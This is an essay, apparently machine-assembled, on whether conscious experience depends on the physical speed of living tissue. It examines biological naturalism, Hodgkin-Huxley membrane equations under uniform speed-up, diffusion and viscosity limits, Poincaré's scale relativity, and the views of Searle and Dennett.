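# Does experience depend on the physical speed of living tissue? Biological naturalism, ion-channel and chemical rates, and accelerated analog circuits

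## What do biological naturalists claim, and how fast does living nervous tissue work?

Consciousness here means felt experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced this formula in 1974, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes it as a baseline definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The philosopher John Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, says that consciousness begins when a person wakes from a dreamless sleep and continues until they fall asleep again, die or go into a coma. Pain, anxiety, the taste of beer and working out a crossword all count, as do dreams. Self-consciousness requires more, since an animal can be in pain without thinking about itself. Intelligence is also separate, at least conceptually, because it concerns what a system can do.

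Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, not on what the system is made of. Philosophers worked the view out fully only in the last third of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates it with an admittedly crude account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to make a creature wince, feel anxious, believe that its body has been harmed and want the state to end. In humans, the activity of certain nerve fibres might play this role. If something made of silicon played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too.

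That account doesn't specify how long any process takes. This is even clearer in the early version that Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, which treats a mind as a machine following a table of instructions. Each instruction states that if the machine is in state $S_i$ and receives input $I_j$, it goes into state $S_k$ and produces output $O_l$. The table specifies the order of the steps but not their duration. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about digital computation in general, whose theory counts steps regardless of how long each one takes. The paper also quotes an awkward question that follows. If someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience, does the experience stretch over the whole interval, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause?

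Functionalists can also hold that timing matters. Fine-grained functionalism, as Campero and colleagues label the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view, holds that the organisation that matters for experience includes small-scale detail, such as timing and cell chemistry, which few materials could reproduce.

Biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on biological properties. On the account of Searle, who named the view, neurobiological processes cause consciousness, and consciousness is itself a higher-level feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a state of water and not a second substance. Searle calls consciousness a biological phenomenon in exactly the same sense as digestion and photosynthesis. He meant this view to replace both dualism, which puts mind and matter in separate realms, and the kind of materialism that denies subjective experience altogether.

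Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. A bacterium, for example, could be alive without being conscious. Seth does not endorse biopsychism, the thesis that all living things are conscious, and he does not insist that life must use carbon. His reasons concern the way organisms maintain themselves. Searle's formula is about what produces experience in brains and, taken alone, leaves open whether something else could produce it too, whereas Seth's version rules out anything that is not alive.

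Biological naturalism, as Godfrey-Smith (2026) understands it in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, holds that what a system does depends on its physical make-up, in ways that matter to having a mind. He says it is a misreading to take the view as a claim about special stuff, according to which two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and still differ in whether they are conscious.

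Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide biological naturalism according to whether biology gives a system abilities to process information that nothing else could have. If it does not, and biology matters simply for what it is, the view cannot be tested. A surgeon could in principle replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that does equivalent processing. The patient would behave as before and still insist on being conscious, so no experiment could support the claim that experience had faded. If biology does confer unique abilities, the view is testable, but its defenders have to show both that the abilities are unique to biology and that consciousness needs them. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that the untestable, special-stuff version could be true, and object only that it is bad science.

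The same division applies to speed, though they don't draw that inference themselves. The pace of living tissue might matter only as part of what the tissue is, in which case no report from a faster copy could settle whether experience depends on that pace. If it matters because of what the tissue can do at that pace, someone has to identify that ability.

### How a neuron signals

A neuron is a cell with a thin fatty membrane. The fluid on both sides of the membrane is salty and contains ions, which are electrically charged atoms. Sodium ions are plentiful outside the cell and potassium ions inside, and at rest the membrane leaks potassium more readily than sodium. This creates a voltage across the membrane, with the inside several hundredths of a volt negative relative to the outside.

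Ions cross the membrane mostly through ion channels, protein pores that let them pass when open. Some channels respond to the membrane voltage and others to a chemical that binds to them. Both kinds open and close by changing shape, and the rates at which they do so are called their gating kinetics. Random thermal motion drives the change, so a single channel opens at an unpredictable moment and only the average over many channels is regular.

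A spike, the neuron's basic signal, begins when incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold. Sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, which makes the inside more positive and opens more sodium channels. Shortly afterwards, those channels close on their own, slower potassium channels open, and potassium flows out, bringing the voltage back down. Meanwhile, the surge triggers the same process in the neighbouring stretch of membrane, so the spike travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre. At the far end, the spike lets in calcium, which causes small packets of a chemical transmitter to empty into the narrow gap before the next cell. The transmitter molecules diffuse across the gap, wandering at random until some hit receptors on the other side. The receptors change shape, channels open, and the second cell's voltage begins to change.

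How quickly the membrane voltage changes depends partly on the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. If the membrane has capacitance $C$ and leaks charge through a conductance $g$, a small voltage disturbance decays with the time constant $\tau = C/g$. After one time constant, about 37 per cent of the disturbance remains.

Every spike lets a little sodium into the neuron and a little potassium out. The difference in ion concentrations between inside and outside would eventually run down, so protein pumps push the ions back against their natural direction of flow. The pumps run on ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule, which the neuron makes mainly from glucose and oxygen. Seth argues against treating this metabolism as separate from the neuron's signalling, and cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels in which some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

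Some chemical signals also travel well beyond the gap between two cells. Dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas of the brain, and nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes. Seth repeats the philosopher Rosa Cao's point that silicon replacements for neurons would need to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.

### How long these processes take

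Most of the durations below come from *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024). Two rows are calculated from a published speed or frequency.

| Process | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spike travelling 10 cm along the fastest axons | about 0.8 ms | calculated from 120 metres per second in Farisco and colleagues |
| Passage from one cell to the next, including diffusion of the transmitter and the receptor's change of shape | milliseconds | Farisco and colleagues |
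| One cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm of synchronised firing | 25 ms | calculated from the frequency in Searle |
| Psychological timescales | 50–200 ms | Farisco and colleagues |
| Signal from the senses reaching consciousness | about 300 ms | Farisco and colleagues |
| Non-genetic change in the brain's connections during development | hours to days | Farisco and colleagues |
| Human brain development after birth | about 25 years | Farisco and colleagues |

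Textbook physiology fills some of the gaps between these rows with order-of-magnitude figures. A spike lasts a millisecond or two at any one point on the membrane, and the channels that produce it open and close within that time. The membrane time constant of many neurons is around ten milliseconds. Receptors that act through chemical reactions inside the cell take from a tenth of a second to minutes to have their effect, and the cell replaces most of its proteins over days or weeks. The time diffusion takes grows with the square of the distance, so diffusion has no characteristic speed. A molecule that goes ten times as far needs about a hundred times as long. Crossing the gap between two cells therefore takes far less time than spreading through the surrounding tissue, as nitric oxide does.

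Brain processes range from a spike, which takes about a millisecond, to development, which takes 25 years. That is a difference of nearly twelve powers of ten, and even without development, a spike and the replacement of a protein differ by about eight. "The speed of the brain" therefore has no meaning unless one specifies the process. Comparisons with computers suffer from this ambiguity. Farisco and colleagues write that standard computers process information up to eight orders of magnitude faster than the human brain, and they compare the speed of nerve impulses with the speed of light. But they give the speed of light as 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> metres per second, which is a hundred times too high. With the correct value, the ratio is about 2.5 million, a little over six orders of magnitude, and it compares only signal velocities.

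These processes also affect one another. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out a view that Milinkovic and Aru call biological computationalism. On this view, activity at every scale, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, is so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. If this is right, speeding up only the ion channels would disturb far more than the channels, but it does not follow that speeding up everything together would disturb anything.

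### The question about speed

An accelerated analog circuit is an electronic circuit whose continuous voltages follow the equations of neurons, but faster than biological neurons do. Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) ran such circuits on the BrainScaleS-2 system at 1,000 times biological speed in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, so changes that take a neuron milliseconds took the circuit microseconds.

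Suppose that a much larger circuit of this kind copied the electrical dynamics of a whole brain. A biological naturalist will probably deny that it has experiences, and can point to the missing ions, membranes and metabolism. Whether its speed is a further reason depends on the difference between absolute and relative rates. A process's absolute rate is how fast it runs in seconds, measured against something outside the system. Relative rates are the ratios between the speeds of processes within one system, and they stay the same if all of those processes speed up together. A perfect copy at 1,000 times the speed would change every absolute rate but leave the relative rates the same. The question is whether experience depends on the absolute rates of living tissue, only on the relative ones, or on neither.

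Hardly anyone has directly addressed whether experience depends on the physical speed of living tissue, so most authors' answers have to be inferred from what they say matters for consciousness. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano comes closest to a direct claim about timing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) summarises him as tying consciousness to the continuous real-time dynamics of biological systems. This doesn't settle whether speed matters, because dynamics at any speed can be continuous and unfold in real time, including those of the accelerated circuit.

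Seth lists "fine-grained timing relations" among the things that the standard theory of computation leaves out, because only the order of steps matters in that theory. A uniform speed-up, however, could preserve the relations between timings. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner objects that properties like these may not be unique to living things, and cites an earlier BrainScaleS machine as hardware that already uses them. Searle mentions temperature, which affects how fast chemistry runs, but only as one of several background conditions. He says that whatever brain activity suffices for consciousness would presumably do so only in a living subject whose brain is active enough and at an appropriate temperature.

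Farisco and colleagues discuss speed at some length, but as part of a hypothesis about what consciousness is for. They suggest that conscious processing may be an evolutionary strategy for organisms with limited memory and limited capacity to process data, and that a machine fast enough to do the same tasks might not need it. Consciousness could have evolved because it was useful to slow brains without slowness being any part of what makes a brain conscious now.

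## If every process in a brain ran faster by the same factor, would anything be different?

For the electrical part of a brain the question has an exact answer, because physiologists have equations for it. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, described a patch of membrane from the squid's giant nerve fibre as a small electrical circuit. In modern notation, their main equation is

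$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - \bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

The left side is the current that charges the membrane. $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $t$ is time, and $C$ is the capacitance, the charge a square centimetre of membrane stores per volt. On the right, $I$ is the current arriving from outside the patch, such as from an electrode or another cell. The other three terms are the currents carried through the membrane by sodium ions, potassium ions and the remaining ions (the "leak"). Each is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, multiplied by a driving voltage. The three currents would stop at the voltages $E_{Na}$, $E_K$ and $E_L$ respectively, and each grows as $V$ moves away from its own stopping voltage.

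$\bar g_{Na}$ and $\bar g_K$ are the conductances with every channel open, and $g_L$ is the constant leak conductance. Most of the time the sodium and potassium channels are shut, and the numbers $m$, $h$ and $n$, each between 0 and 1, account for that. One can picture a potassium channel as having four gates, all of which must be open. If $n$ is the fraction of gates that are open, $n^4$ is the fraction of channels that conduct. A sodium channel has three $m$ gates, plus an $h$ gate that shuts it again shortly after the others open. The gates follow

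$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(V)\,(1-n) - \beta_n(V)\,n$$

with equations of the same form for $m$ and $h$. Here $\alpha_n$ is the rate at which closed gates open and $\beta_n$ the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage, and together they are the gating kinetics. Hodgkin and Huxley doubted that this picture of the gates was physically correct, but the equations worked well. They predicted that a spike would travel along one particular fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

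### Two ways to make the same spike faster

Take any solution $V(t)$ of these equations and define a fast copy, $V^*(t) = V(kt)$. The copy runs through the same voltages in the same order and reaches each of them $k$ times sooner. Define fast copies of the gates in the same way. By the chain rule, everything in the copy changes $k$ times as fast as it did in the original at the corresponding moment. For the potassium gates this means

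$$\frac{dn^*}{dt} = k\alpha_n(V^*)\,(1-n^*) - k\beta_n(V^*)\,n^*$$

which is the old equation with both gating rates multiplied by $k$. For the voltage it means

$$C\frac{dV^*}{dt} = k\,\big[\,I(kt) - I_{ion}\,\big]$$

where $I_{ion}$ is the sum of the three ionic currents at the copy's voltage and gate positions. Two different membranes obey this equation. Dividing both sides by $k$ gives

$$\frac{C}{k}\frac{dV^*}{dt} = I(kt) - I_{ion}$$

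A membrane's voltage can be made to follow exactly the same path $k$ times faster in either of two ways. The low-capacitance copy has $1/k$ of the original capacitance, with the same conductances and equally large input currents. The high-conductance copy has the original capacitance, but its input currents and every conductance are multiplied by $k$. In both copies, the gating rates must be $k$ times as high and the input currents must change $k$ times faster.

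Hodgkin and Huxley used the same substitution to calculate a spike in a warmer fibre without recalculating their tables. Instead of multiplying every gating rate by a factor $\varphi$, they kept the old rates, multiplied the capacitance by $\varphi$ and changed the unit of time to $1/\varphi$ milliseconds. In their model, warming a nerve speeds up the gates but doesn't change the capacitance or the maximum conductances, so the speed-up isn't uniform and the spike changes shape. With gating rates 3.84 times as high, the falling part of the calculated spike became shorter by nearly that factor, and the rising part by less.

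The two copies differ in how fast a spike travels along a fibre. Current flows along the inside of the fibre, so the speed depends on how well the fluid there conducts. By Hodgkin and Huxley's formula for conduction speed, a spike in the low-capacitance copy travels $k$ times faster with the fluid unchanged. In the high-conductance copy it travels only $\sqrt{k}$ times faster, about 32 times for $k = 1{,}000$, unless the fluid also conducts $k$ times better. Without that change, spikes would reach distant cells late relative to everything else, and the speed-up would no longer be uniform.

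### Charge, power and heat

The charge needed to change a membrane's voltage is its capacitance times the voltage change. A square centimetre of squid membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad, so a change of a tenth of a volt takes at least $10^{-7}$ coulombs, or roughly 6,000 ions per square micrometre. In the high-conductance copy, the currents are $k$ times larger and last $1/k$ as long, so each spike moves the same charge as in the original. The pumps therefore return the same number of ions and use the same energy per spike, but there are $k$ times as many spikes per second, so they use $k$ times as much power.

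In the low-capacitance copy, the currents are no larger than before and last $1/k$ as long, so each spike moves $1/k$ as much charge and uses $1/k$ as much energy. Spikes also come $k$ times as often, so the power that goes into membrane currents stays the same. At $k = 1{,}000$, however, a spike would involve only about six ions per square micrometre. The equations describe current as a smooth flow, but with so few ions, the number crossing any small patch of membrane would vary widely at random. A real membrane built this way would therefore break the equivalence, which is exact only in the equations.

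A low-capacitance copy would be hard to build. Capacitance falls as a membrane gets thicker, so a membrane a few nanometres thick would have to grow to several micrometres, more than the width of many axons. The high-conductance copy would run out of space. By textbook figures, the squid fibre has a few hundred sodium channels per square micrometre, each about ten nanometres across, so there is room for a few dozen times as many, but not a thousand times.

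Suppose someone solved this and built a high-conductance brain with $k = 1{,}000$. The human brain uses about 20 watts, according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, or about 15 according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. At the higher figure, the fast brain would need 20 kilowatts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's mass at about 1,350 grams and its consumption at about 400 kilocalories a day, so the fast brain would use 400,000 kilocalories a day, about as much as 200 people eat, and release about 15 kilowatts of heat per kilogram. Without cooling, it would warm by about four degrees a second and go from body temperature to boiling in about 15 seconds. Blood flowing a thousand times faster could carry the heat away, but that would mean about 12 litres a second through the head, and the body would still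 have to get rid of the heat in a room that had not sped up.

The 20 watts also power work that isn't in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, such as recycling transmitter and replacing proteins. Multiplying the whole figure by 1,000 assumes that all of this work happens a thousand times as often and uses the same energy each time. On that assumption, the low-capacitance brain would need extra power for its chemistry, though not for its membrane currents, so it would save less power than it first appears to.

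### Diffusion

Diffusing molecules have no capacitance or conductance to adjust. The time they take to cover a typical distance $L$ is about

$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{6D}$$

where $D$ is the diffusion constant, which depends on the molecule and on what it moves through. To cover the same distance in a thousandth of the time, the molecule needs a diffusion constant a thousand times as large. If $D$ stays the same, it covers only $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$ of the distance, or about 1/32.

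Santos, Lourenço and colleagues (2012), in *Nitric Oxide Inactivation Mechanisms in the Brain*, measured how fast nitric oxide, the gas in Cao's point about silicon neurons, diffuses and decays. They injected a few billionths of a litre of nitric oxide solution into the brains of anaesthetised rats and recorded its arrival at an electrode 200 to 350 micrometres away. Fitting the signals to an equation for diffusion and decay gave a diffusion constant of $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ square centimetres per second in the cortex and a half-life of 0.64 seconds. At these values, a molecule gets about 92 micrometres from where it started in one half-life.

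If everything except diffusion ran a thousand times faster, the reactions that remove nitric oxide would speed up too. Its half-life would fall to 0.64 milliseconds, and the distance it spreads would fall from 92 micrometres to about 2.9. Mouse cortex has about one synapse, or junction between neurons, per cubic micrometre, so a sphere with the original radius contains over three million synapses, while one with the smaller radius contains about a hundred. Nitric oxide that would have reached many surrounding cells would barely leave the cell that released it.

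The absolute distances are uncertain. *Nitric Oxide Signaling in Cardiovascular Physiology and Pathology* gives a reach of 100 to 200 micrometres, whereas *The role of nitric oxide in pre-synaptic plasticity and homeostasis* describes a calculation in which the concentration around a single active synapse falls tenfold within 0.7 micrometres. Some half-lives measured in brain slices are as short as a hundredth of a second. The factor of 32 doesn't depend on these values, because it is the ratio between how far the same molecule diffuses in its lifetime before and after the speed-up.

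Transmitters crossing from one cell to the next travel a shorter distance, but they would be affected as well. By textbook figures, diffusion across the gap takes somewhat less than a microsecond. That is negligible in a transmission lasting a millisecond, but at $k = 1{,}000$ the whole transmission has to finish within a microsecond, and diffusion alone would take most of that time.

Could $D$ be a thousand times larger? For a small ball in a liquid, the Stokes-Einstein relation gives

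$$D = \frac{k_BT}{6\pi\eta r}$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $\eta$ is the liquid's viscosity, $r$ is the radius of the ball and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which has nothing to do with the speed-up factor $k$. Nitric oxide is a molecule of two atoms, so $r$ can't shrink by much. Raising $T$ a thousandfold would mean about 310,000 degrees. Clearing obstacles out of the tissue would hardly help either, since Santos and colleagues measured a diffusion constant only slightly higher in a plain gel, $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

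That leaves viscosity, which has a floor. Trachenko (2023), in *Constraints on fundamental physical constants from bio-friendly viscosity and diffusion*, derives a minimum for the kinematic viscosity of any fluid (viscosity divided by density):

$$\nu_{min} = \frac{1}{4\pi}\frac{\hbar}{\sqrt{m_e m}}$$

Here $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, $m_e$ is the mass of the electron and $m$ the mass of one molecule of the fluid. For water this is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ square metres per second, roughly a fourteenth of the value at body temperature. So even water as thin as physics allows, at its normal density, would be far too viscous.

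Thinner water would also speed up different reactions by different amounts. Trachenko considers the opposite case, a world with more viscous liquids, and concludes that life there would not simply run in slow motion. One reason is that the rates of biological reactions vary with viscosity $\eta$ as $1/\eta^n$, with $n$ from 0.3 to 2.4 depending on the reaction. By the same formula, a tenfold drop in viscosity would double the rate of a reaction at the low end of that range and multiply the rate of one at the high end by 250. Another reason is that thickening can stop a process altogether. Blood and other protein solutions, for example, begin to coagulate explosively at a critical point that depends on viscosity.

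Real tissue therefore can't run uniformly a thousand times faster. Any attempt to speed it up would change the relative rates of its processes as well as the absolute ones, so even someone who thinks only relative rates matter could doubt that the accelerated tissue would have normal experiences.

### If the clocks sped up too

To separate absolute rates from relative ones, one has to imagine physics rescaled so that the same kinds of process all run faster by one common factor. Trachenko's formulas can be used to work out what this would take, although Trachenko does not consider this case. In the rescaled physics, all masses stay the same, Planck's constant, the speed of light and the charge of the electron are multiplied by $k$, and the energy of thermal motion is multiplied by $k^2$. The size of an atom, which is proportional to $\hbar^2/m_e e^2$, stays the same. The shortest time in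 which a molecule can move to a new place in a liquid, proportional to $\hbar^3/m_e e^4$ for fixed masses, becomes $k$ times shorter. The minimum viscosity rises by a factor of $k$, but thermal energy rises by a factor of $k^2$, so diffusion speeds up by a factor of $k$, as required.

Suppose first that these changes apply only inside one person's skull, with $k = 1{,}000$. Every ratio between the brain's internal rates stays the same, but measured against those rates, one second of someone else's speech now lasts as long as 17 minutes did before. An observer with an ordinary clock could easily tell that the brain was fast, and so could its owner, because the world would seem almost to have stopped. If the room and everyone in it sped up as well, the owner would have to look beyond the room to notice a difference.

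In the limiting case, every process everywhere speeds up by the same factor $k$, with gravity strengthened to match. Clocks, hearts and the atoms that define the second all run $k$ times faster. Nobody could detect the difference, because every measurement compares one thing with another and none of the comparisons has changed. The mathematician Henri Poincaré makes the same point about size in *The Relativity of Space*. If everything became a thousand times larger overnight, including beds, bodies and measuring rods, nobody would notice in the morning. He concludes that it would be better to say that "nothing at all has happened". A later essay in *Dernières pensées* extends this to time. If all phenomena slowed down and all clocks slowed with them, nobody would notice, whatever law the slowing followed.

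Poincaré qualifies this by distinguishing psychological relativity, in which a change escapes every instrument, from physical relativity, in which the equations of nature keep their form. Multiplying all lengths by a constant might alter the equations, and so might multiplying all rates. If brains, rooms and clocks all sped up while the speed of light stayed the same, a physicist could detect the change by measuring the speed of light. The speed of light also limits the possible speed-up. Light is only about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest spikes, so with $k$ above that figure, spikes in a brain of normal size would have to travel faster than light.

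Anyone who claims that experience needs some absolute rate therefore has to say what that rate is measured against. One candidate is the environment, perhaps because a mind has to keep pace with the things it perceives and acts on. But then the claim is about the ratio of the brain's speed to that of its surroundings, and someone who counts the surroundings as part of the system will call that a relative rate. The alternative is to use physical constants, for instance by requiring that ion channels open within a certain number of periods of a caesium atom's radiation. This standard is definite, but its defenders would have to explain why a caesium atom that plays no part in the brain's activity should matter to what the person feels.

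### Three things a view might require

A view that connects experience with the pace of living tissue could be making any of three claims.

Experience could require an absolute rate, just as the note A in modern tuning requires 440 vibrations a second. If so, the sped-up brain in the ordinary room might lose its experiences or have different ones, even though its internal history was the same apart from the speed.

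Experience could instead depend on relative rates rather than absolute speed. In a neuron, for example, sodium gates must open faster than potassium gates, and nitric oxide must last long enough, relative to the spikes that release it, to reach other cells. The rescaled brain meets all these conditions because speeding up every process by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

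Experience could instead require a kind of process that happens to have a rate. Rusting is slow, but iron that combined with oxygen and water in a second would still have rusted. If experience requires ions to cross membranes or cells to maintain themselves chemically, then under actual physics those processes will run at roughly their usual rates. The rates themselves would not be required, so the rescaled brain, which still has the ions and the chemistry, would meet the requirement.

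A second test uses a different physical process, such as current in transistors, that follows the same equations. The table assumes that the substitute copies all the relevant proportions.

| What experience requires | Rescaled physics, 1,000 times faster | Different physics, 1,000 times faster | Different physics at biological speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute rate | missing | missing | present |
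| A set of relative rates | present | present | present |
| A kind of biological process | present | missing | missing |

A view can combine these requirements, for example by requiring metabolism whose reactions run at the right relative speeds. Someone who denies that a fast electronic copy has experiences might think experience requires a certain absolute speed or a certain kind of process. To find out which, it would help to ask whether they think the same copy would have experiences if slowed to biological speed, and whether they think the rescaled brain would have them.

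## Does Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers make its speed matter?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rulebook to look up the shapes of the Chinese characters he receives and send others back, and people outside take these for a native speaker's answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, or for any other mental state that is about something. He holds that brains produce such states through what he calls their causal powers.

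Searle holds that anything other than a brain that produced mental states would need "causal powers equal to those of the brain". He means this condition to be trivial, since whatever produces an effect must have the power to produce it. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he says he hopes this sounds tautological, because it is. The other system needn't resemble a brain in any further way, just as an aeroplane doesn't need feathers to share birds' capacity to overcome gravity.

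*The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) applies the same reasoning to consciousness. Searle notes that digestion comes in several varieties but that "not anything can be digested by anything", and he guesses that the chemistry of consciousness will turn out to be at least as restricted. He also points out that chemists have produced photosynthesis artificially by duplicating the chemical process; a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

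Searle says repeatedly that other materials might have the brain's causal powers. If Martians had minds and only green slime in their heads, he argues, the slime would have those powers. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allows that, for all anyone knows, a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Two years later he called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the powers of neurons, but he presented this as a judgement about silicon that evidence could overturn.

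Searle doesn't say what the brain's causal powers are, and he even allows that neurons and synapses may be the wrong parts of the brain to look at (Searle 1998). That makes it hard to derive any claim about speed from his view, because if we don't know which brain process produces consciousness, we can't say which process's rate would matter.

Searle mentions the speed of computers but not the speed of brains. In his radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) says that it doesn't matter how rapid a computer's calculations are. He means that a program which gives a machine no understanding at one speed gives it none at a higher speed either. This leaves open whether experience would change if a brain's chemistry ran faster.

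### Which powers need a minimum speed?

The book that grew out of the radio lectures compares the brain to an engine. If a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles an hour, says Searle (1986), in *Minds, Brains and Science*, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least an equivalent power output. He uses the comparison only to show how trivial his conclusion is, but it happens to involve a rate. An engine's power is the energy it delivers per second:

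$$P = \tau\omega$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, or turning force, on the shaft and $\omega$ is how fast the shaft turns. An engine producing 60 kilowatts at 6,000 turns a minute needs a torque of about 95 newton metres. Another engine can produce the same power at 3,000 turns a minute with twice the torque. So the car needs energy at a certain rate, but the engine's parts don't have to move at any particular speed.

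Searle later used an artificial heart as his example instead, in a 2014 essay that the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but it can help engineers design an artificial heart that does. The artificial heart turned out not to need muscle tissue. Searle says nobody yet knows how much of the brain's biochemistry an artificial brain would need.

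A pump can be too slow. A resting adult's heart moves around five litres of blood a minute, by textbook figures, and a replacement that moved half a litre would still pump but would not keep the patient alive. The patient needs a certain rate of flow rather than a certain heart rate, since some implanted pumps push blood with a spinning rotor and leave little or no pulse. The minimum flow is relative to how fast the body uses oxygen. If all the patient's tissues used it at a tenth of the normal pace, half a litre a minute might be enough. A heart can also be too fast, because its chambers need time to fill between beats.

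Photosynthesis is different because a leaf in dim light still makes sugar, only more slowly. If the plant uses sugar faster than the leaf makes it, the plant will eventually starve even though photosynthesis continues. Flight, Searle's other favourite comparison, is an intermediate case, since a wing needs a minimum airspeed to hold up a given weight but a hot-air balloon can stay up without moving.

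Searle's view is compatible with any of these patterns. If brains produce consciousness as leaves produce sugar, a slower or faster brain could still be conscious, as long as the same process went on. If consciousness is more like circulation, there may be a minimum rate, but someone would have to explain what sets it, as the body's needs do for circulation. His view therefore permits experience to depend on speed without implying that it does. This is an inference from his general claims about causal powers, since he doesn't discuss this case.

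In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman objects that an artificial heart duplicates only some of a heart's powers, since it doesn't skip a beat in a moment of terror or grow stronger with exercise. Surgeons can accept this because they know the patient needs the heart to pump blood to survive. Nobody knows which of the brain's powers are necessary for consciousness, so the speed of its chemistry may or may not be one of them.

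Searle suggests how scientists might find out what is essential to consciousness. He imagines that they discover a factor, $x$, in the nervous systems of people and of the animals that seem clearly conscious, and that removing $x$ from a person always causes unconsciousness and restoring it always brings consciousness back. They could then reasonably think that $x$ helps to cause consciousness, and look for it in doubtful cases such as snakes. Searle expects the real physiology to be messier. In principle, scientists could extend the same method to speed by making $x$ run faster or slower without removing it, and checking whether the person stayed conscious.

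### A brain replaced with silicon

Searle's best-known case of a brain made from another material comes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. As the deterioration spreads, they keep adding chips until they have replaced your whole brain. Searle describes three possible outcomes, and he thinks logic alone can't rule out any of them.

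In the first, your mental life goes on as before. The chips have the brain's power to cause experience as well as its power to control behaviour.

In the second case, your experience gradually shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays normal, so nobody watching can tell. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see, you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, outside your control, that you see a red object.

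In the third case, your experience is unaffected but you slowly lose the ability to act. The doctors decide that you are brain-dead and consider unplugging the system, while you hear every word. Searle points out that similar cases exist, since Guillain-Barré syndrome can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious.

Searle takes the three outcomes to show that consciousness and behaviour could exist without each other. He accepts that behaviour is evidence of consciousness and that consciousness ordinarily helps to produce behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion.

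The story doesn't specify how fast the chips work internally. In the first two outcomes they must at least send their signals on time, or the patient's behaviour would change. The third outcome implies something about speed, though Searle doesn't draw the inference. If a person can be conscious without being able to act at all, a brain should be able to be conscious without acting at the right pace. A brain running a thousand times too fast or too slow would be very bad at conversation, but on Searle's view that isn't much reason to doubt that it is conscious. So he can't easily tie experience to the brain's speed relative to its surroundings, at least not on the ground that a mind has to keep up with the world. He can still hold that the process inside the brain has to run at some rate in order to cause experience.

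### Dennett on fast thinking

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) thinks that keeping up with the world is what matters. In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* that replies to Searle, he agrees that the brain has remarkable causal powers but disagrees with Searle about which ones are important.

Dennett sets out two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first, (S) for Searle, is that no program by itself could produce what a brain produces, namely mental states that are about things. The second, (D), is that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to do what a brain does in controlling "the swift, intelligent, intentional activity exhibited by normal human beings". He considers (S) incoherent as Searle means it. He isn't convinced that (D) is true, but thinks it might be, because computers might be too slow.

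Dennett's argument begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings couldn't exist, because in two dimensions the wires of a richly connected brain would have to cross. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then be as richly connected as you like, but it would be slow, and a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. He adds that only speed relative to the environment matters. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor without losing anything.

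The same reasoning counts against computers that do one thing at a time, and in favour of machines that, like the brain, do many things at once. Dennett reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. The largest supercomputers now exceed $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second, so that gap has closed, if the two kinds of operation are comparable. But Dennett also considers that Sejnowski's figure may be far too low, because each neuron might use the molecules inside it, such as enzymes, to compute its response. A microchip simulating those molecules would be larger than they are. Even though electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses, the chip might not keep pace with the molecules, in which case only living tissue might be fast enough.

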